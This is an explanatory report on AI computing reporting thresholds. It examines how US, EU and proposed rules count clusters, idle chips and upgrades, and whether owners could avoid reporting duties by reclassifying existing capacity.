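# Whether reclassifying existing computing capacity as upgrades avoids AI reporting thresholds

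## Computing clusters, reporting thresholds and the question of existing capacity

A reporting threshold for AI computing is a size limit, in a law or a proposed rule, above which the owner of a large collection of AI chips must notify a regulator or undergo a review. Governments have defined these limits in calculations per second, in a score used in US export controls, and in megawatts of electricity. An owner usually has some capacity already, which may include thousands of chips that are switched off, and a rule written for new construction may or may not cover those chips when they are turned on. The question is whether an owner can avoid such a rule by describing existing capacity as a minor addition, such as an "upgrade".

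### Chips, clusters and the wish to count them

An AI chip is a processor that performs many trillions of arithmetic operations a second, mostly to multiply large grids of numbers. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end data center chips, which excludes the cards in gaming computers. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, although it is no longer the newest chip and by January 2026 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Analysts convert other chips into H100 equivalents, and by that measure the world held more than 15 million.

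Engineers mount the chips in servers and the servers in racks. According to IFP, a US think tank, a rack can hold several dozen computers along with switches, power supplies and batteries, and a data center can have corridors of dozens or hundreds of racks. A computing cluster is a set of AI chips connected by network links fast enough for them to work on one task. A data center is a building that can house several clusters, and one cluster can span several buildings. Sastry and colleagues use the word "cluster" for any amount of computing that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Legal definitions are more specific and differ from one another.

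Sastry and colleagues give the AI safety argument for governments to know who owns large computing clusters. Clusters are easier to track than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to see. A cluster of thousands of chips fills a large building and draws a great deal of power, its chips can be counted, and few companies make them. An official who wants to know who could train or run powerful AI systems can therefore look for the clusters. The paper's options include an international chip registry and compulsory reports from cloud providers, although its many authors disagree about which options are desirable.

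Export control is a more immediate reason, because the United States restricts where its best chips may go and the countries that receive them often cannot track them. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) found this understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose their customers, and a company that rents out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

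The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) finds that no source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Warren urged the EIA to require annual reports, partly to check whether seven technology companies keep a March 2026 promise to pay for the power they need. Owners disclose much more to regulators in confidence than they do in public. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in a Texas state audit answered the grid operator's questions. But when the operator asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, only six had indicated they were willing by December 3.

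Reports cost money and can expose commercial secrets, so Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any reporting scheme. That requires a threshold, which gives every owner near it a reason to care how capacity is counted. The same paper lists evasion and circumvention among the problems of governing AI through hardware.

### Two kinds of threshold

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the calculations done in a job, while FLOP/s measures how many a machine can do each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the A100, the chip before the H100, as an example. It can do 312 trillion FLOP/s, so a week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying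 this by the number of chips gives the size of the training run.

Some legal thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model, and others to the speed of a computing cluster. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. A 2024 US proposal included both kinds of threshold. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) lists them as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

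The model threshold counts the total operations used in training, while the cluster threshold measures how many operations a cluster can perform per second. A cluster rated at exactly 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days. A cluster with a tenth of that capacity would need just under four months, or longer in practice, since real training runs fall short of the rated speed. Its owner could therefore cross the model threshold while staying well below the cluster threshold. A large cluster can also exceed the cluster threshold before it has performed any operations, because its capacity doesn't depend on whether it has been switched on.

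Heim and Koessler say one merit of training thresholds is that they are hard to circumvent. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker, and so less risky, model. That reasoning doesn't apply to clusters. In a footnote, they distinguish the cluster threshold as concerning "the mere possession of computing infrastructure". This infrastructure can be used to train models or to run finished ones. An owner who moves ten thousand chips from one heading to another in the company's records loses no computing power. If the new heading carries a lighter duty, the wording of the rule, rather than a loss of capability, has to deter avoidance.

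### Units and conversions

An H100 can do about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up sixteen binary digits, and twice that with coarser 8-bit numbers. A threshold of 10^20 operations per second therefore equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 50,500 at 8-bit. An owner of 70,000 H100s would be well below the threshold at 16-bit precision and well above it at 8-bit, so a rule that doesn't name the precision leaves it unclear whether that owner has crossed the threshold.

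US export controls avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts, according to the official definition as reposted by GOMSA (2026). The speed must be for dense matrices, without skipping zeros. An H100 has 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP at 16-bit, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same result at 8-bit. The November 2026 US export rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives about 750.

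Megawatts are harder to convert because a chip's power rating excludes the other equipment and cooling it needs. The H100 draws 700 watts, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's data on AI clusters, multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 to account for processors, switches and storage, then by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building. The table is based on the result, about 1.45 kilowatts for each installed H100.

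| Line | H100s | TPP | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | 758 | 12 million | 1.1 MW |
| 20 MW | 13,800 | 218 million | 20 MW |
| 50 MW | 34,400 | 545 million | 50 MW |
| 10^20 operations per second, 8-bit | 50,500 | 800 million | 73 MW |
| 75 MW | 51,600 | 818 million | 75 MW |
| 10^20 operations per second, 16-bit | 101,000 | 1,600 million | 147 MW |

The power figures are less certain than the rest. Epoch AI's separate estimate for data centers at peak operation, based on Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, gives a total multiplier of 2.44. For an H100, that comes to 1.7 kilowatts, which lowers the chip counts at the 20, 50 and 75 megawatt thresholds to about 11,700, 29,300 and 43,900. Nearly all of the difference comes from the building's overhead, which Epoch AI puts at 1.14 on average across a year and 1.4 at full load. The lower chip counts are probably more accurate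 for a rule that measures peak demand.

Power figures also depend on which equipment they cover. The Decoder's article says the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold as of 2025 need about 30. Epoch AI's figure includes a multiplier of 2.5 to account for everything other than the chips. Without it, the estimate is 12 gigawatts, which roughly agrees with The Decoder's figure. Some rules also count only the computing equipment. The EIA has proposed a survey with a threshold of 1 megawatt of such equipment, which is about 785 H100s and, by coincidence, almost the same as the export rule's threshold.

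A threshold set in megawatts also allows more computing power over time. Epoch AI's guide assumes that the computing done per watt grows 1.26-fold a year. At that pace, a 50-megawatt site can double its computing power in three years by replacing old chips with new ones, without using more electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it virtually impossible to get an accurate chip count from power use alone, since chips don't necessarily draw their rated power and the equipment around them varies.

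### Capacity that exists already

Suppose a rule sets a reporting threshold of 25,000 H100-equivalents. A company has 30,000 H100s in one data center, of which 20,000 are running and 10,000 are installed but unpowered. The company then switches on the remaining 10,000 and records the work as an upgrade.

A company with 20,000 working chips switches on another 10,000 that it already owns, without buying or building anything that day. It may have owed a report since it came to own its 25,001st chip, in which case the switch-on changes nothing. The duty may instead start with the switch-on, or it may never start because the rule applies only to purchases or construction. The answer depends on which machines the rule adds together, what event triggers the duty, the earlier level from which the rule measures an addition, and whether the law treats an upgrade more lightly than an expansion. Here,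 "reclassification" means presenting existing capacity, or a large addition, under a label that carries a lighter duty.

The result depends on the unit used to set the threshold. The running chips need about 29 megawatts by the lower estimate. All 30,000 chips need 44 megawatts by that estimate and 51 by the higher one, so whether the company exceeded a 50-megawatt threshold would depend on an assumption about cooling. Under a threshold of 12 million TPP, the company was already far over before it switched on the idle chips.

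Chips installed in racks without power are one form of existing capacity. They count toward the site's rated capacity but add almost nothing to its electricity use, so a rule based on installed equipment and a rule based on consumption will give different results. Owning such chips is not in itself suspicious. Operators also reserve electricity before they need it, a practice Malaysia's government plans to discourage. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a data center that reserves 100 megawatts, uses 50, and would still have to pay for the other 50.

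Chips in storage are further from use. They may be in crates at the same address or in a warehouse elsewhere, and because they aren't connected to anything, it is doubtful that they count as part of a cluster. They appear in purchase and import records, but they draw no power, so power meters don't detect them. Tom's Hardware notes that chips may be deployed long after they are imported, so an honest operator will often have some in storage.

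The last form is capacity in use for other work, such as serving a finished model to customers, which the owner could switch to training a new one. These chips already count in every measure of size, so the switch changes only their purpose, and only a rule that depends on purpose will detect it. The November 2026 export rule does depend on purpose, and it can apply to chips already installed abroad when their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

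### The rules as of December 2026

Few duties of this kind are in force. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had introduced cluster reporting in the United States, which removed the mandate for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the proposal with the 10^20 threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the bureau's November 2026 export rule has applied since November 19 and formally rescinded the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, but the new rule requires licenses, not reports. Most of the activity has moved to electricity and to the states. New York's governor ordered a pause on large data centers in July, as WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports. In late November she had yet to decide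 on a stricter bill from the legislature, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). California has enacted reporting laws that generally take effect on January 1, 2027, which Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026) summarizes. The Texas audit is a single exercise, due to be completed on December 10. The EIA's survey is still a proposal, as are a bill in Congress, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), and Malaysia's disclosure law, which the government expects to bring to Parliament in 2027. Illinois negotiators failed to agree on a reporting bill in the legislature's fall session, but CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that they hope to have a new text by December 18.

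## Which machines are counted as one cluster

Each of these thresholds applies to a total, so an owner has to know which machines to count. Six buildings with 20,000 H100s each could count as one cluster of 120,000, which exceeds 10^20 operations per second, or as six clusters that each fall far short of that. The aggregation rule is the part of a reporting rule that determines which machines are counted together.

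Drafters have used four tests to decide which machines count as one cluster: whether they share a site, how fast the network between them is, whether the same party controls them, and whether they work together. A rule can require several of these at once or accept any one of them. Five texts show the range of approaches: Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked; the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal, which would have turned the order's cluster threshold into a regulation; S. 4214, a Senate bill from March 2026; the November 2026 export rule, the only one of the five in force; and a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI.

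### Site, network, control and use

The 2023 order includes a site test, which requires the machines to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" (Federal Register, 2023). Inspectors can check this fairly easily because buildings have fixed addresses, but the test misses a cluster that spans several buildings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, AI clusters now typically have more than 100,000 accelerators, and limits on power, cooling and space are pushing operators to spread them over several buildings, campuses or even regions. With its Virgo network, introduced in 2026, Google intends to treat a whole campus as a single system. Operators still have a reason to keep machines together when they can, because signals take time to travel even through optical fiber. A site test used alone can also include too much, since a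 building with twenty tenants may hold thousands of chips that never exchange data.

A network test counts machines as one cluster if the links between them are fast enough, measured in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange results constantly, so fast links suggest that an owner built the machines to work as one. The test can treat separate buildings as one cluster, but it misses machines that cooperate over slower links. It also has to define which speed counts, because a server may have eight network ports and two halls may have hundreds of cables between them. The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal don't specify whether the limit applies to a port, a server or all the links between two halls. The MIRI treaty is clearer because it adds up the bandwidth between separate machines.

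A common-control test adds together what several legal entities own if the same party owns or directs them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) covers an entity's equipment along with that of any entity that "controls, is controlled by, or is under the common control of" it. A company therefore can't make its data center count as smaller by moving half of it into a subsidiary. The test doesn't add together machines that one AI developer rents from three unrelated companies and runs together.

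A rule can also count sites together because they are under common control, even if nothing links them. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes a Senate permitting bill whose protections for electricity customers apply to data centers with a demand of 20 megawatts or more, either at one site or across several under common ownership or control. Three unconnected 8-megawatt data centers with one owner would meet that threshold, with a combined demand of 24 megawatts. S. 4214 also has a 20-megawatt threshold, but it adds up only sites with some connection, so those three would not meet it.

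A joint-use test counts machines as one cluster if they work together. The export rule adds up separate data centers that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", a phrase quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This can cover distant sites however slow their links are. But software and contracts determine which machines share work, and an operator can change both quickly. A rule based only on current joint use would also exclude idle capacity, such as a switched-off data hall, until someone turned it on.

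### What "transitively connected" means

The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal both apply to machines that are "transitively connected". Suppose a fast cable links building A to building B and another links B to C, but none runs directly from A to C. Data from A can reach C through B, so all three buildings are transitively connected and their chips count together under the network test. Without the word "transitively", an owner could argue that A and C were separate because no cable joins them. The same argument would split up almost any cluster, since most servers connect to each other through switches rather than directly.

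One way to apply the test is to draw a dot for every machine and a line for every link that exceeds the speed limit. Machines connected by lines, whether directly or through other machines, form one cluster, and its capacity is the sum of the capacities of its chips. If machine C's only connection is a cable to machine B, and the cable's speed is below the limit, C's chips are not counted in B's cluster.

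The order set the thresholds at over 100 Gbit/s for network speed and 10^20 operations per second for computing capacity. These figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined new ones. The order joined the conditions with "and", so machines had to share a data center as well as a fast network. Machines in two buildings linked by a fast cable could count as one cluster only if "a single datacenter" could mean a campus, which the clause leaves unclear.

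The Commerce Department's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), raised the minimum link speed to 300 Gbit/s, dropped the requirement that machines be in a single data center, and kept the capacity threshold. Raising the minimum speed can only split clusters, since slower links no longer count, while dropping the site requirement can only join them, since links between buildings now do. The net effect for a given owner depends on how its machines are connected.

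The department gave no reason for moving from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, and its notice describes the change inconsistently. The notice says the proposal includes the technical conditions from the order, but then invites comments on "proposed updated collection parameters" with the higher speed. The draft regulation contains only the higher speed. One possible reason for choosing 300 is that it falls between two generations of Nvidia servers. The A100 servers had a 200 Gbit/s network port for each chip, and the standard H100 servers that followed have 400 Gbit/s ports. This is a guess that nothing in the notice confirms.

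Another inconsistency, which could matter more, is that the request for comments refers to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, while the draft regulation refers to "data center networking". The broader wording clearly covers a fast enough cable between two cities. But an owner could argue that "data center networking" means only the cabling within a site, which would bring back much of the site test that the drafters had removed.

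Neither text has a common-control clause. Ownership doesn't affect a cluster's size, but it does affect who has to report, because the duty falls on whoever acquires, develops or possesses a cluster. If two subsidiaries each own half of one, neither possesses the whole. Their parent company might, but neither text specifies whether a parent possesses what its subsidiaries own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the proposal, defined "company" to include "any other organized group of persons". That might cover a corporate group, although the bureau's own examples are academic institutions and research centers. The proposal also covers the foreign branches of US entities. It doesn't mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which are separate entities under foreign law.

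### Idle chips and the "theoretical maximum"

Both US texts measure a cluster by its "theoretical maximum" capacity, which is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed. Hours of use, electricity consumption and current workload don't affect the result. For the company with 30,000 H100s, the figure is about 3 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, including the 10,000 chips that are idle. The order also refers to a "potential large-scale computing cluster", which suggests that unused capacity counts.

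The chips must be connected, so those in storage don't count under either text. Racks that are installed and cabled but have no power are harder to classify. Their cables may be capable of 400 Gbit/s, but no data moves through them while the switches are off. Neither text requires a link to be live, and reading that requirement into "connected" would defeat much of the purpose of a theoretical maximum, since an owner could shrink the cluster by cutting the power to some of its machines. The better reading is that installed, cabled chips count even without power, though neither text settles the point.

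Both texts limit the count to capacity "for training AI". That capacity is a theoretical maximum, so it depends on what the machines could do, even if their chips now serve a finished model to customers. An owner might still argue that the wording excludes those chips.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also depends on which rated speed is used. Neither text specifies the precision, although the word "maximum" favors the faster 8-bit figure and so the lower threshold of about 50,500 H100s. The 2024 proposal adds that the rating must be "without sparsity". Nvidia's chips can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles their advertised speed, and the 2023 order didn't say whether to use the doubled figure. With that figure, about 25,300 H100s would have been enough. The Federal Register notice also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations,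 as manufacturers' ratings already do. An owner who counted them as one would have halved the reported capacity.

### Three later texts

S. 4214, which would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers, covers buildings and equipment on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" if the same entity or group owns or operates them. The bill doesn't say what kind of connection counts. Read literally, it would cover sites in two different states joined by a fiber link. But courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, here "contiguous" and "adjacent", so a judge might expect the sites to be close together.

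The control test applies whether a site has one occupant or several. Two unrelated tenants' racks aren't counted together merely because they are in the same building. They might be if the landlord operates both, but the U.S. Senate text doesn't specify what counts as operating someone else's racks.

A group of buildings must also meet one of two conditions. The first is that it is in use for developing or running AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define with a number. The second is that it has more than 20 megawatts of rated power capacity or peak load, and either has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Because rated capacity is enough, an idle hall can meet the second condition. A hall with air cooling and low-power racks doesn't meet it, whatever its size, so the bill would cover it only under the vaguer "at scale" condition.

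The export rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies to one data center or to several "linked data centers". Law firms describe that term differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) refers to networking that lets facilities operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads "and" replicating data. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins the three functions with "or". If all three are required, two sites that share work but don't replicate each other's data aren't linked. If one is enough, a backup connection could link sites that never compute together, although they would still have to operate as a unified whole.

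The rule's purpose supports the broader reading. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", as quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Holland & Knight describes linked data centers as separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource. None of these accounts mentions a minimum network speed or a requirement that the sites have the same owner.

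As WilmerHale explains, the export rule also differs in counting only the computing power that companies from China and other restricted countries receive, not every chip on the site. If a data center with 100,000 H100s rents 500 of them to such a company, only about 7.9 million TPP counts, which is below the threshold. Common control matters for customers, because a company registered elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country.

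Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the access of separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s, each would receive about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but their combined 12.7 million would exceed it. Fewer machines are needed to reach the threshold with newer hardware. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks exceed 12 million TPP, according to the National Law Review article's calculation.

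MIRI's draft treaty has the widest aggregation clause of the five. It treats chips as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between the machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if a network lets them perform workloads together. The size limit is 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/6,300 of the US threshold at 16-bit precision. The treaty's examples include three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. Capacity is the sum of the chips' TPP ratings, so switching chips off doesn't reduce it.

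The treaty's definition doesn't test who controls the chips, and mostly doesn't need to, because chips in one building count together whoever owns them. But this means that three small companies that each rent space for one eight-chip server in the same building would form a covered cluster, although none of them has more than half the limit and they may not know about each other. The opening wording is also loose, because it covers any "set of AI chips" above the limit as well as any networked cluster. Taken literally, 17 H100s in 17 countries would be such a set, and the three tests for a networked cluster would be redundant, which the drafters presumably didn't intend.

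### One campus under five texts

Suppose a parent company has three data halls, A, B and C, in separate buildings on adjoining plots. Each holds 40,000 H100s. One subsidiary owns A and B, and another owns C, which is fully installed and cabled but not powered on. The link between A and B runs at 400 Gbit/s and the link between B and C at 200 Gbit/s, however they are measured. No cable runs directly from A to C. The racks are liquid-cooled.

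One hall has a capacity of 4.0 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, two together have 7.9 × 10^19, and all three have 1.19 × 10^20. The company therefore exceeds the US threshold at 16-bit precision only if all three halls, including the dark one, are counted as one cluster. At 8-bit precision, two halls are enough. These figures leave out the doubling for sparsity.

Under the 2023 order, the network test joins all three halls because both links exceed 100 Gbit/s. The site test still separates them if "data center" means a building, but not if it means a campus. Under the 2024 proposal, A and B form one cluster and C is separate, because C's only link is below 300 Gbit/s. Under S. 4214, all three count as one data center with a rated capacity of about 174 megawatts. Combining them doesn't change the result, because each hall needs about 58 megawatts and exceeds the 20-megawatt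 threshold on its own.

The export rule applies to data centers outside the United States, so suppose the campus is in Malaysia and a company with a Chinese parent rents 500 H100s in hall A and 500 in hall B. Each hall provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the halls are linked, the total is 15.8 million, which is above it. The dark hall, which nobody has access to yet, adds to the total only if the operator is going to rent it to such a customer, because the rule covers a data center that "is providing or will provide" access.

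| Text | How the three halls count | Is dark hall C in the count? | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Three clusters if a data center is a building, one if it is a campus | Yes | Only as one cluster |
| 2024 proposal | Two clusters: A with B, and C alone | Yes, but separately | Not at 16-bit; A with B at 8-bit |
| S. 4214 | One data center | Yes, by rated power | Yes, and so is each hall alone |
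| November 2026 export rule | One group if the halls pool their work | Only if a restricted customer has or will have access | Yes for the 1,000 rented chips, if A and B are linked |
| MIRI draft treaty | One cluster | Yes | Yes, and so is each hall alone |

If the company replaces the 200 Gbit/s link between B and C with a 400 Gbit/s one, the 2024 proposal would count A, B and C as a single cluster of 120,000 H100s, which is over the threshold at either precision. The company's records could accurately describe this as a network upgrade, since it has bought no chips and switched none on, even though C's cluster has grown from 40,000 chips and A and B's from 80,000. But one subsidiary owns 80,000 of the chips and the other owns 40,000, so neither owns enough to reach the threshold at 16-bit precision, and the proposal has no clause that assigns the whole cluster to their parent.

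## What triggers a report, and where idle capacity falls

Holding a cluster above the threshold doesn't always create a duty to report it. A possession-based rule applies to anyone who holds that much capacity, however and whenever they acquired it. An event-based rule applies only when something happens, such as a purchase, a construction start or a permit application. If only purchases trigger the rule, it doesn't cover a cluster bought before the rule took effect.

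Under a possession-based rule with a threshold of 25,000 H100s, the company with 30,000 must report even while 10,000 of them are idle. Switching those on later doesn't affect that duty, whatever the company calls the change. Under an event-based rule that lists only purchases and construction, switching them on doesn't require a report, even if the company describes the work accurately.

### From "possess" to "coming into possession"

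The White House's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. Covington & Burling's *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024) quotes that clause beside the wording of the 2024 proposal, which covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession". Coming into possession is an event, so an owner that has had a cluster for three years possesses it but isn't coming into possession of it.

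The Commerce Department gave no sign that it meant to narrow the duty. The preamble, the explanation printed before the draft regulation in the Federal Register, repeats "acquire, develop, or possess" and extends the duty to companies that "have developed" large clusters. It also estimates that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, which would be an odd way to count future reporters if existing clusters were exempt. However, another passage defines the reportable activities as developing a model or cluster, or intending to do so within six months, and does not mention possession. US courts generally start with a regulation's text and turn to the preamble when it is ambiguous.

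Under the draft, an owner would notify the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter of any "applicable activities", including those planned for the following six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the owner would have 30 days to answer. The preamble and the draft regulation differ on what follows. According to the preamble, a company keeps filing "for as long as" it meets the reporting requirements, and once it no longer does, it files seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing has changed. Under the draft regulation, an owner with no applicable activities in a quarter affirms that, and after seven such quarters in a row it need not report again until its next applicable activity.

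Under the preamble's version, an owner that builds a large cluster and then leaves it unchanged keeps reporting for as long as the cluster exists, whereas under the draft regulation's version the reports could stop after 21 months, even if the cluster is still running at full capacity. Covington & Burling read the duty as continuing. The law firm Steptoe (2024) describes both the continuing reports and the exit after seven affirmations but doesn't discuss how they fit together.

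### Four owners under the 2024 proposal

The following cases use the 16-bit threshold of about 101,000 H100s and assume that all links are fast enough to count.

The first owner acquired and developed a cluster of 150,000 H100s, finishing a year before the regulation took effect. It plans no changes, so it has nothing to declare for the next six months. It doesn't owe quarterly updates either, because those apply only to companies that have already filed. The argument that it must report relies on the preamble, the order's use of "possess", and the purpose of the proposal, which was partly to find out which companies had the hardware to develop powerful models. A judge might accept the rule's "coming into possession" as a clumsy paraphrase of "possess". But the owner has the better argument on the text, because the drafters knew the order said "possess" and chose a different phrase.

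The bureau might have known about this cluster anyway. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful models or planning to. A company that only rented out its chips might not have received it. The draft regulation lists four topics for the bureau's follow-up questions. None of them mentions clusters, although the order had asked for each cluster's location and total computing power. The list isn't exhaustive, so the bureau could have asked for those details, but only after the owner had notified it.

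Another owner has 90,000 H100s and adds 20,000, which takes its cluster from 8.9 × 10^19 to 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second. The threshold applies to the whole cluster, and the owner is "developing" one that exceeds it. The owner could argue that it already possessed the cluster and acquired only the new chips, which are well below the threshold, but this argument is weak. Calling the addition an upgrade wouldn't reduce the owner's reporting duty, because the draft regulation has no category for upgrades.

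This owner would also have to report in advance. If by April 15 it had planned a September installation, its notification on that date would have to include the work, because the notification covers plans up to October 15. If it decided in May, the work would go into the July 15 notification. An owner could cross the threshold without advance notice only if it planned and finished the work between two quarterly dates, and even then the preamble requires reports of activities during the past quarter.

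Suppose an owner uses a new cable to join two clusters it already possesses, each with 60,000 H100s, which takes the total above the threshold. The draft regulation defines a cluster by its connections, so the more natural reading is that the cable creates a new cluster and the owner must report it. That would hold even if the owner removed the cable after a single training run, and it would still owe the quarterly affirmations afterwards. The owner could argue that "developing" a cluster means building one, and that laying a cable is ordinary network maintenance.

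The last owner has 80,000 connected H100s and another 30,000 in crates, which it bought two years ago, before the rule began. Installing the crated chips creates a cluster of 110,000, which the owner would have to report just as it would if the chips were new. The owner might argue that it came into possession of the crated chips when it bought them, but the draft regulation concerns possession of a cluster, and chips in crates aren't connected to one.

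The result changes if those 30,000 chips are already installed and cabled but lack power. On the better reading of "theoretical maximum", they have counted since they were connected, so switching them on doesn't enlarge the cluster. If the owner connected them after the rule took effect, it should have reported the cluster then. If it connected them earlier, its cluster was already above the threshold when the rule took effect. It can then argue, like the owner of 150,000 chips, that no reportable event has occurred and that it can turn on the 30,000 chips without notifying anyone. The order's word "possess" would have covered this owner if the department had used it in the regulation.

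### What became of the proposal

President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, immediately halted its requirements for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* lists proposed rulemaking among the efforts that stopped. The bureau's proposed rule would have added section 702.7 to its survey regulations. Those regulations still ended at section 702.6 on July 20, 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15* (2026), a continuously updated but unofficial online version of the federal code.

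The bureau doesn't appear to have published a formal withdrawal of the proposal. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a government list of regulatory actions completed in fiscal 2025, doesn't include the proposal among the Commerce Department's entries, but this is weak evidence because the list covers only certain kinds of action. The bureau's general survey rules remain in the code and make compliance mandatory. The bureau can use a survey to ask what a company holds on a given date, which avoids the problem with "coming into possession", but only companies that receive the survey have to answer.

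### Annual reports from existing data centers

The European Union already requires recurring reports from data centers, although their purpose is to measure energy use and sustainability. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), the operator of a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year. The regulation doesn't single out AI. Based on Epoch AI's figures for an H100 and the equipment around it, 500 kilowatts is enough for only about 390 chips. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* lists three conditions that together require a company to report: it operates a data center, the data center is in Ireland, and the installed equipment reaches 500 kilowatts. None of these depends on when the operator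 bought the equipment or what it calls later work.

Idle chips count if they are installed. The regulation adds up the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, which is the same whether or not the equipment is running. The company with 30,000 H100s would have about 38 megawatts of installed equipment, including the idle racks, and would have to report both before and after switching them on. The report also has to include actual electricity consumption, so a regulator could see that a site uses far less power than its equipment is built to draw, and could see consumption rise the following year. Chips stored in a warehouse wouldn't be included in either figure.

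Averaging could delay a site's first report. If installed demand changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site with 300 kilowatts through September and 700 for the last three months has an average of 400. The regulation requires averaging for the reported figure but doesn't specify whether it also applies to the 500-kilowatt threshold. If it does, the operator wouldn't have to report this site for that year, but would for the next one as long as the equipment stayed in place.

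According to the Uptime Institute, a data center research and advisory organization, most EU countries didn't enforce the first reporting deadlines in 2024 because they hadn't yet given operators the identification numbers needed to file. Germany and the Netherlands, which already had national laws, were exceptions. The European Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures confidential and publish only totals, so outsiders can't compare a data center's report with what they know about its chips.

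Two matching bills in the US Congress would create a similar annual duty for larger sites, requiring operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Senate version is S. 4727, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), and the House version is H.R. 9183. A site exceeds the threshold if either its maximum rated power capacity or its peak load is above 50 megawatts. A site with electrical systems rated at 60 megawatts would therefore be covered even if its working chips draw only 20, and turning on the rest wouldn't change whether it has to report.

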